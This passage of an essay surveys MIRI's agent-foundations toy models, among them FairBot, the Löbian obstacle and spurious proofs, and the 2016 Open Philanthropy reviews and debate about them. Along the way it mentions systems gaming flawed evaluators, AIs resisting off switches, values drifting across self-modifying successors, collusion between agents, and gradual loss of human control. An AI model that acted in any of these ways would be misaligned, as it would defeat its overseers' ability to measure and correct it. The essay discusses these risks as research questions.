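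If that measure is flawed, a system can improve its score without getting better at the real task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore lets the system search for better evaluators as well as better agents. This comes closer to an agent that revises its own standards. However, the system can change how it judges its successors only if the new evaluator passes an independent check against known correct answers.

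## How to judge whether a toy result bears on advanced AI

AI agents can now improve their own code without proving anything, so it is fair to ask why anyone building advanced AI should care about FairBot or the Löbian obstacle. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked experts to assess some of MIRI's work and published their answers as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Soares (2016) replied point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The two documents show where supporters and critics of toy models disagree and how much they agree on.

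### The case for toy models

The argument begins with a test of understanding, which is whether you could write a program that solves the problem with unlimited computing power. You could for chess, because a program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly, so you would only need to find a shortcut. But nobody has a generally satisfactory program for deciding whether an agent should trust a successor smarter than itself, even with unlimited computing power, so the difficulty can't just be a lack of speed.

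Soares describes MIRI's method as imagining how to design a safe AI that runs on a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles that nobody knows how to overcome even in principle.

*Embedded Agency* uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment, to illustrate the kind of understanding that is missing. No computer can run AIXI, but it gives a clear account of what such an agent would do. It can do this because the agent is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is part of its environment, may have copies there, and can change its own workings. There is no equally clear account of how a real agent should reason.

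Soares studies toy agents in formal logic even though he writes that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He uses logic because it is the main tool mathematics has for handling claims like "this program outputs 7", and says he would happily use a better one. Logic also makes failures hard to ignore. Löb's theorem settles whether an agent that relies on Peano Arithmetic would trust its successor, whereas people could argue about a vaguely described agent without resolving the question.

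Supporters of the method worry that our basic concepts of agency stop working once the agent is part of its world, and that developers who still rely on those concepts will misunderstand the powerful systems they build. They don't expect real AI to fail the way the toy agents do. *Embedded Agency* explicitly rejects the idea that a future system will cause an accident because it is bad at counterfactuals. On this view, the work is closer to science than engineering, because it starts from what researchers find confusing rather than from the requirements of a particular system.

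In an email that Soares included with his replies, Yudkowsky predicted that any technique people eventually use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. He expected that the complicated parts of current results would not carry over. He thought most of the benefit comes from stating a problem clearly enough for others to see that it is open.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI with an off switch. People start by joking that it might be dangerous to hold the switch. They make progress by realising that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to whether someone presses it, then solving that problem assuming unlimited computing power, and only much later finding a solution that works with real machine learning. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for an indifferent AI failed, but Yudkowsky still counts it as progress because it showed others what to fix.

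By Yudkowsky's standard, the valuable part of the research on self-modification is the simple observation that an agent can't accept its successor's proofs without checking them. The details of Marcello's waterfall, the infinite sequence of ever weaker systems, matter much less.

### Clarity, tools and necessity

Three claims about a toy model need separate evidence: that it clarifies a problem, that the work gives us useful tools, and that we will need these tools to build safe AI. It is easy to accept the later claims on evidence that supports only the first.

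A model clarifies a problem if it corrects a mistaken belief, as the toy agents have done several times. For example, the mathematicians and computer scientists Critch consulted couldn't correctly explain what two bounded FairBots would do, and few people would have guessed that an agent could take $5 instead of $10 because of a valid proof. These corrections are valid even if no AI ever searches for proofs.

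Showing that the work yields tools requires an example of someone using them. Soares's best example starts with two papers from 2016 on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One paper's method respects logical relationships, so if two statements can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The other's picks up patterns, so given many digits of π, it should assign about the same probability to some distant digit being 5 as to its being 3. Soares agrees with the reviewers that neither paper is very impressive alone. But the simplest ways of achieving the two goals turned out to conflict, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction, which is a tool for theorists.

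Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-trust in the proof assistant HOL4 had a more practical aim. Soares wanted to encourage people who verify software to develop tools that can handle programs that change themselves. He said the point was never to build AI out of theorem provers. In 2016 Kumar was leading a follow-up project, but progress was slow because HOL needed further development.

The claim of necessity is the hardest to support. It requires that advanced AI will face problems of self-reference that current theory doesn't cover, that developers won't solve them in their ordinary work, and that AI will be unsafe if the problems remain unsolved. *Embedded Agency* says ordinary development is unlikely to resolve all the conceptual difficulties, but it leaves the wider debate open and presents its problems as an intellectual puzzle.

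Soares thought most of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers stemmed from two questions: how hard it is to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and how easily basic research can change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Researchers cannot answer either question by proving theorems about toy agents, which helps explain why years of new theorems have not ended the dispute.

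### What the reviewers said

Soares counts twelve reviewers, eight of them outside experts and four of them Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The two groups were judging different things.

An outside expert on proof assistants reviewed Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on HOL and called it "an important milestone" towards analysing systems that partly understand themselves. As far as the reviewer knew, no one had previously shown that a general-purpose proof assistant could support a tower of self-trust of any height. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the paper had no case study of a program that actually updates itself, and the reviewer saw no sign of a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer recommended building an example that ordinary software developers could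 appreciate.

Open Philanthropy's advisers read the same paper and doubted that the problem would matter. One thought it would probably not arise for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do. This adviser also expected future AI to learn to reason through training, so that its reliability would be tested by experiment rather than proved. The adviser still rated the work about as promising as other proposals in AI safety, and wrote that anyone who thought the question was settled had probably not engaged seriously with the argument for the work. A second adviser rated it less promising than usual, because AI will probably reason by heuristics and, even if it doesn't, there are easier ways around the obstacle. One is to give the first agent enough extra axioms for a fixed number of generations.

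The praise and the doubts are compatible because the outside expert mainly judged the quality of the result, while the advisers judged whether the problem would matter for AI. Both advisers said they weren't well qualified to judge the result's quality, and the outside expert addressed its relevance to AI only briefly.

Reviewers were harsher about "Inductive Coherence", one of the two papers on probabilities for mathematical statements. An outside reviewer saw no reason to think the properties it guarantees are the right ones. Its algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and someone who has to act early can't tell how close the current answer is to the final one. An adviser added that a stronger system isn't necessarily safer. A system that misses some mathematical pattern can be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain, and one that satisfies the paper's definition might still be wrongly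 certain of something when it has to act. The same criticism applies to any theorem that only describes what an agent will do in the long run.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports a consensus that the research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the leading AI systems use deep learning, so that outcome looks more likely than it did then. However, none of the three papers in the published reviews is about cooperation between programs, so the reviews provide little evidence about FairBot.

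### Real systems don't act on proofs

The second adviser's main objection was that real AI will reason by heuristics. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who was also affiliated with MIRI, makes this objection at greater length in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He points out that AI succeeded after it moved from logic to statistical learning. He thinks that seeking logical certainty makes agents too inefficient to act intelligently, and that they don't reach certainty anyway. An agent might prove from its map that a road leads to the hospital, but the proof is only as reliable as the map and the memory that stores it.

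Soares replies that if a heuristic approximates a method that doesn't work, the heuristic probably won't work very well either. He adds that the underlying self-reference isn't specific to logic.

He is right about some results but not others. The Troll Bridge problem still arises when an agent uses probabilities that agree with its proofs. But an approximation can avoid a flaw that comes from demanding exactness. For example, a system can't be certain of its own exact probabilities without contradiction, but it can be certain of them to any finite precision. Soares agreed with the adviser that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably not meet an analogue of the Löbian obstacle, so his case for the research doesn't depend on that obstacle ever stopping a practical AI.

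Hibbard also argues, more radically, that agents would avoid the Löbian obstacle if they reasoned about their actions in a theory about a finite collection of objects instead of PA. Using an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd, he puts the information capacity of the universe over the next trillion years at no more than 10¹²⁴ bits. In a theory about finitely many objects, one can replace every "for all" with a long list of cases, so every sentence is decidable and Gödel's theorems don't apply.

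We can test this idea on the original obstacle. Let S(b) be the sentence "action b serves the goal", and suppose the successor uses only proofs of at most n symbols. The first agent needs PA to prove

if S(b) has a proof of at most n symbols, then S(b).

For any fixed n, PA can prove that if S(b) has a proof of at most n symbols, then S(b) holds. If there is such a proof, PA proves S(b). If there isn't, PA can check every candidate of up to n symbols and prove that the "if" part is false. So the impossibility disappears for any fixed n, much as Hibbard suggests.

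But checking every candidate means doing all the successor's thinking in advance. There may be a shorter proof for a particular n, but the agent can't have a single argument that covers every n, because that would amount to proving □S(b) → S(b), and Löb's theorem applies again. A finite universe therefore makes verification possible in principle, and the remaining problem is how much computation it takes. PA is still useful in a finite universe. People often use the infinite set of natural numbers to reason about finite computers, because one general proof is much shorter than a list of cases.

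### People manage without a solution

People predict and trust themselves reasonably well without a theory of self-reference. They have a rough model of themselves, and if they start thinking about their thoughts about their thoughts, they soon stop. An AI with a rough, learned model of itself would probably predict and trust itself reasonably well too.

Self-trust doesn't have to involve proof. Suppose an agent can earn $10 by shutting itself down permanently. It has a good reason to refuse only if it expects its future decisions to be worth more than $10. It therefore has to trust its later reasoning, even though it isn't modifying itself. A good track record would normally be enough to justify that trust.

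The usual reply is that people don't rewrite their own minds. A detailed computer copy of someone's brain might try to become more intelligent by making a billion small changes to itself while keeping its values. To keep the total risk of corrupting those values to about 1 per cent, it could accept an average risk of only one in 100 billion per change. No one's ordinary judgement is that reliable. The copy would have to make far fewer changes or find a much better way to check them, and formal proof is the obvious candidate.

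This shows that rough self-knowledge isn't enough for a long series of changes that can't be undone, but not that proof is the only alternative. The copy could test changes in batches, keep old versions and go back to them when something goes wrong. Proof would also be difficult, because one would first have to state in a formal language what it means for the values to stay the same.

A related objection is that an AI could build only successors that it can analyse. No algorithm can decide everything about every program, but people routinely prove useful facts about software by writing it in a form that is easy to analyse. This approach helps with undecidability, but the Löbian obstacle is a different problem. It arises even when the successor is an exact copy whose code the agent knows completely, because the successor's future actions depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. Choosing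 an easily analysed successor helps only if its actions don't depend on such proofs, which limits what it can do.

### Leaving the problem to the AI

One objection is that an AI smarter than its designers should be better than they are at working out how to trust a successor. A more cautious version is that either the problem will never matter in practice, or developers will have to solve it to get their systems to work.

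Supporters of early research worry that an AI about as capable as a person might solve the problem badly and build a successor with slightly different values. If that successor were capable enough to solve the problem properly, it would preserve the altered values in every later generation. As for the cautious version, people can build things that work before they understand them. *Embedded Agency* makes a similar point about evolution, which produced human brains by brute force, without any understanding of these problems.

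This is more convincing when the flaw shows up as poor performance. An agent that takes $5 when it could have $10 fails visibly, and developers would probably notice and fix it. A gradual change in values could go unnoticed while the system gets better at its tasks.

Taken literally, the Löbian obstacle is a fairly safe failure, because it only makes an agent reject good successors. The danger would arise if a developer or an AI responded to these rejections by dropping the proof requirement without an adequate replacement.

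### Looking where the light is

Perhaps researchers study these problems only because they are easy. Anyone can invent a mathematical object and prove new theorems about it, since nobody else has tried. The outside reviewer who criticised "Inductive Coherence" had glanced at a few other MIRI papers. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but found the choice of problems unexciting and out of touch with computer science.

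Soares accepts part of the description. He says MIRI deliberately looked for questions that don't fit established fields, in the hope that some were neglected rather than hard, and cites the use of Löb's theorem in game theory as an example. A similar and common defence of starting with exact, deterministic agents is that they are the easiest to analyse, and that randomness and limited computation can be added later.

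A toy model can reasonably leave out details as long as somebody adds them later. People have done this for toy models of cooperation, and the results changed in ways nobody could have predicted from the original model. For instance, when PrudentBot's two tests have the same limit, whether it cooperates with its own copy turned out to depend on an unsolved question about proof length.

Researchers can instead start from a working system. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can win after making a certain move, it can also win from the position before that move, and its estimates should reflect this. The adviser expected a study of these estimates to yield, with little effort, stronger results than "Inductive Coherence". The adviser also cited Q-learning, a standard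 method for learning which actions pay off. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good situations are. Researchers who understood this developed a corrected version, which also improved modern systems.

Soares agreed that this is good research, but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help. That may be a good reason for a small organisation to work on something else, but it doesn't make results about toy agents more informative about real ones.

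### Questions for any result

The objections affect some results much more than others, so it is better to assess each result separately. Five questions are useful for this.

- **Which assumption does the work?** Change the assumptions one at a time to see which of them alter the result, then ask whether an advanced AI would satisfy those. It hardly matters to FairBot which programming language its opponent uses, but it matters a great deal that FairBot never overlooks a proof within its budget.
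- **Does the result survive a limit on proof length?** No real system can search forever.
- **Does it survive the move to probabilities?** If so, it probably doesn't depend on formal proof.
- **Has it predicted anything?** The prediction should concern a system outside the model, and it should be one that people wouldn't have made anyway.
- **Would a different toy model give the opposite answer?** If it would, we need a reason to think that one of the models is closer to the real system.

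The table applies these questions to three central results.

| Question | FairBot's cooperation | Spurious proofs | Löbian obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption does the work? | Both agents can read each other's code and find any proof within their budgets | The agent can prove things about its own choice, and treats a conditional as true if its "if" part is false | The agent requires a proof that its successor's conclusions are true |
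| Does it survive a limit on proof length? | Yes, if the budgets are large enough | Yes; with a large enough budget, DIMCID finds one against every opponent | It becomes a question of cost |
| Does it survive probability? | Yes for GroundedFairBot with a reflective oracle; agents that maximise expected payoff defect | Partly, as unreliable estimates for actions the agent rarely takes | Not in the same form |
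| Has it predicted anything? | Not yet outside toy programs | Nothing new about trained systems | No; existing self-improving agents rely on tests |
| Would a different toy model give the opposite answer? | Yes; two agents that defect if they can prove that the other defects will both defect | Yes; an agent with the chicken rule takes the $10 | Yes; an agent that uses PA[K] can approve a copy of itself |

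All three results have a toy model that gives the opposite answer, but how much this matters depends on what one wants to conclude. A single example is enough to show that something is possible, so other programs that defect don't weaken the FairBot theorem as what Levine calls it, a proof of concept. But a forecast that advanced AI systems will cooperate requires showing that they resemble FairBot more than they resemble agents that maximise expected payoff, and nobody has shown this so far.

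An impossibility claim has to cover every design people might use. The Löbian obstacle rules out one kind of proof for approving a successor, but several other ways of approving one remain. It is therefore a useful warning to anyone who plans to rely on that kind of proof, but weak evidence that self-improving AI will be difficult or unsafe.

The result about spurious proofs holds up best on the questions about limits and probability and is weaker on prediction. Its most obvious prediction is that an agent that never tries an action can go on underestimating it, but people who train agents by trial and error already knew this. The toy model adds that more thinking won't correct the mistake.

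Some theorems about agents start from what an agent can do, so they need no analogy between a toy design and a real system. Levine describes one by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. We gradually raise the probability of that factor and note when the doctor switches treatments. At that point both treatments look equally good to the doctor, so we can calculate how effective the doctor thinks they are. Richens and Everitt generalise this method to show that if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, we can extract an approximately correct causal model of that environment from its choices alone.

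The theorem mainly assumes that the agent is competent, which we can measure in a trained system, so we don't have to decide whether a neural network is enough like a theorem prover. But the theorem requires us to know the agent's utility function, applies only when the agent's decisions can't affect the environmental variables that determine the payoff, and doesn't establish whether the agent stores the model anywhere inside itself.

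### The research in 2025 and 2026

People still work on these models, but for somewhat different reasons. Much of the early interest came from the prospect of an AI that rewrites itself and needs to trust the result. Many of the arguments now concern AI agents that deal with one another. Demski's work likewise puts less emphasis on self-modification than it used to and more on trust between different reasoners.

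Levine's September 2026 survey is an invitation to mathematicians, and it covers cooperation between programs alongside problems from probability, algebra, analysis and geometry. His main worry is that people will gradually lose control. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to systems they don't understand. Large institutions currently more or less serve human interests because they consist of humans, and that protection weakens as AI agents replace those humans. He thinks mathematicians can help by defining and measuring the properties we want AI to have. His example is a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the company measures time spent on the site, content that makes people angry or addicted will score well.

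Levine wants to define cooperativeness, among other properties, and his simplest case is programs that read each other's source code. People judge each other's intentions from tone of voice and facial expression, and rely on contracts, treaties and audits when that isn't enough. AI agents that do business with each other could be far more transparent. This argument for studying FairBot assumes only that agents will be able to learn much more about each other than people can, not that they will reason by proof. It also applies to the risk of collusion.

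Levine also points to related work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on what people should tell the agents that act for them. By default, each person tells their agent to play a game as well as it can. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes to the agents' available actions and incentives that leave no one worse off than under this default, however the agents would have played the original game. People don't have to predict how the agents will play, so they don't need a theory of how the agents reason.

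AI can also now do some of the logic and programming this research requires, so researchers have less reason to choose a problem because its proofs are manageable. In 2016 the outside expert saw a shortage of people who could do both. Language models have since written most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code and found the gap in Critch's proof, and Levine worked with AI on his survey. Levine keeps a public collection of open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. He invites them to submit solutions, corrections and problems of their own.
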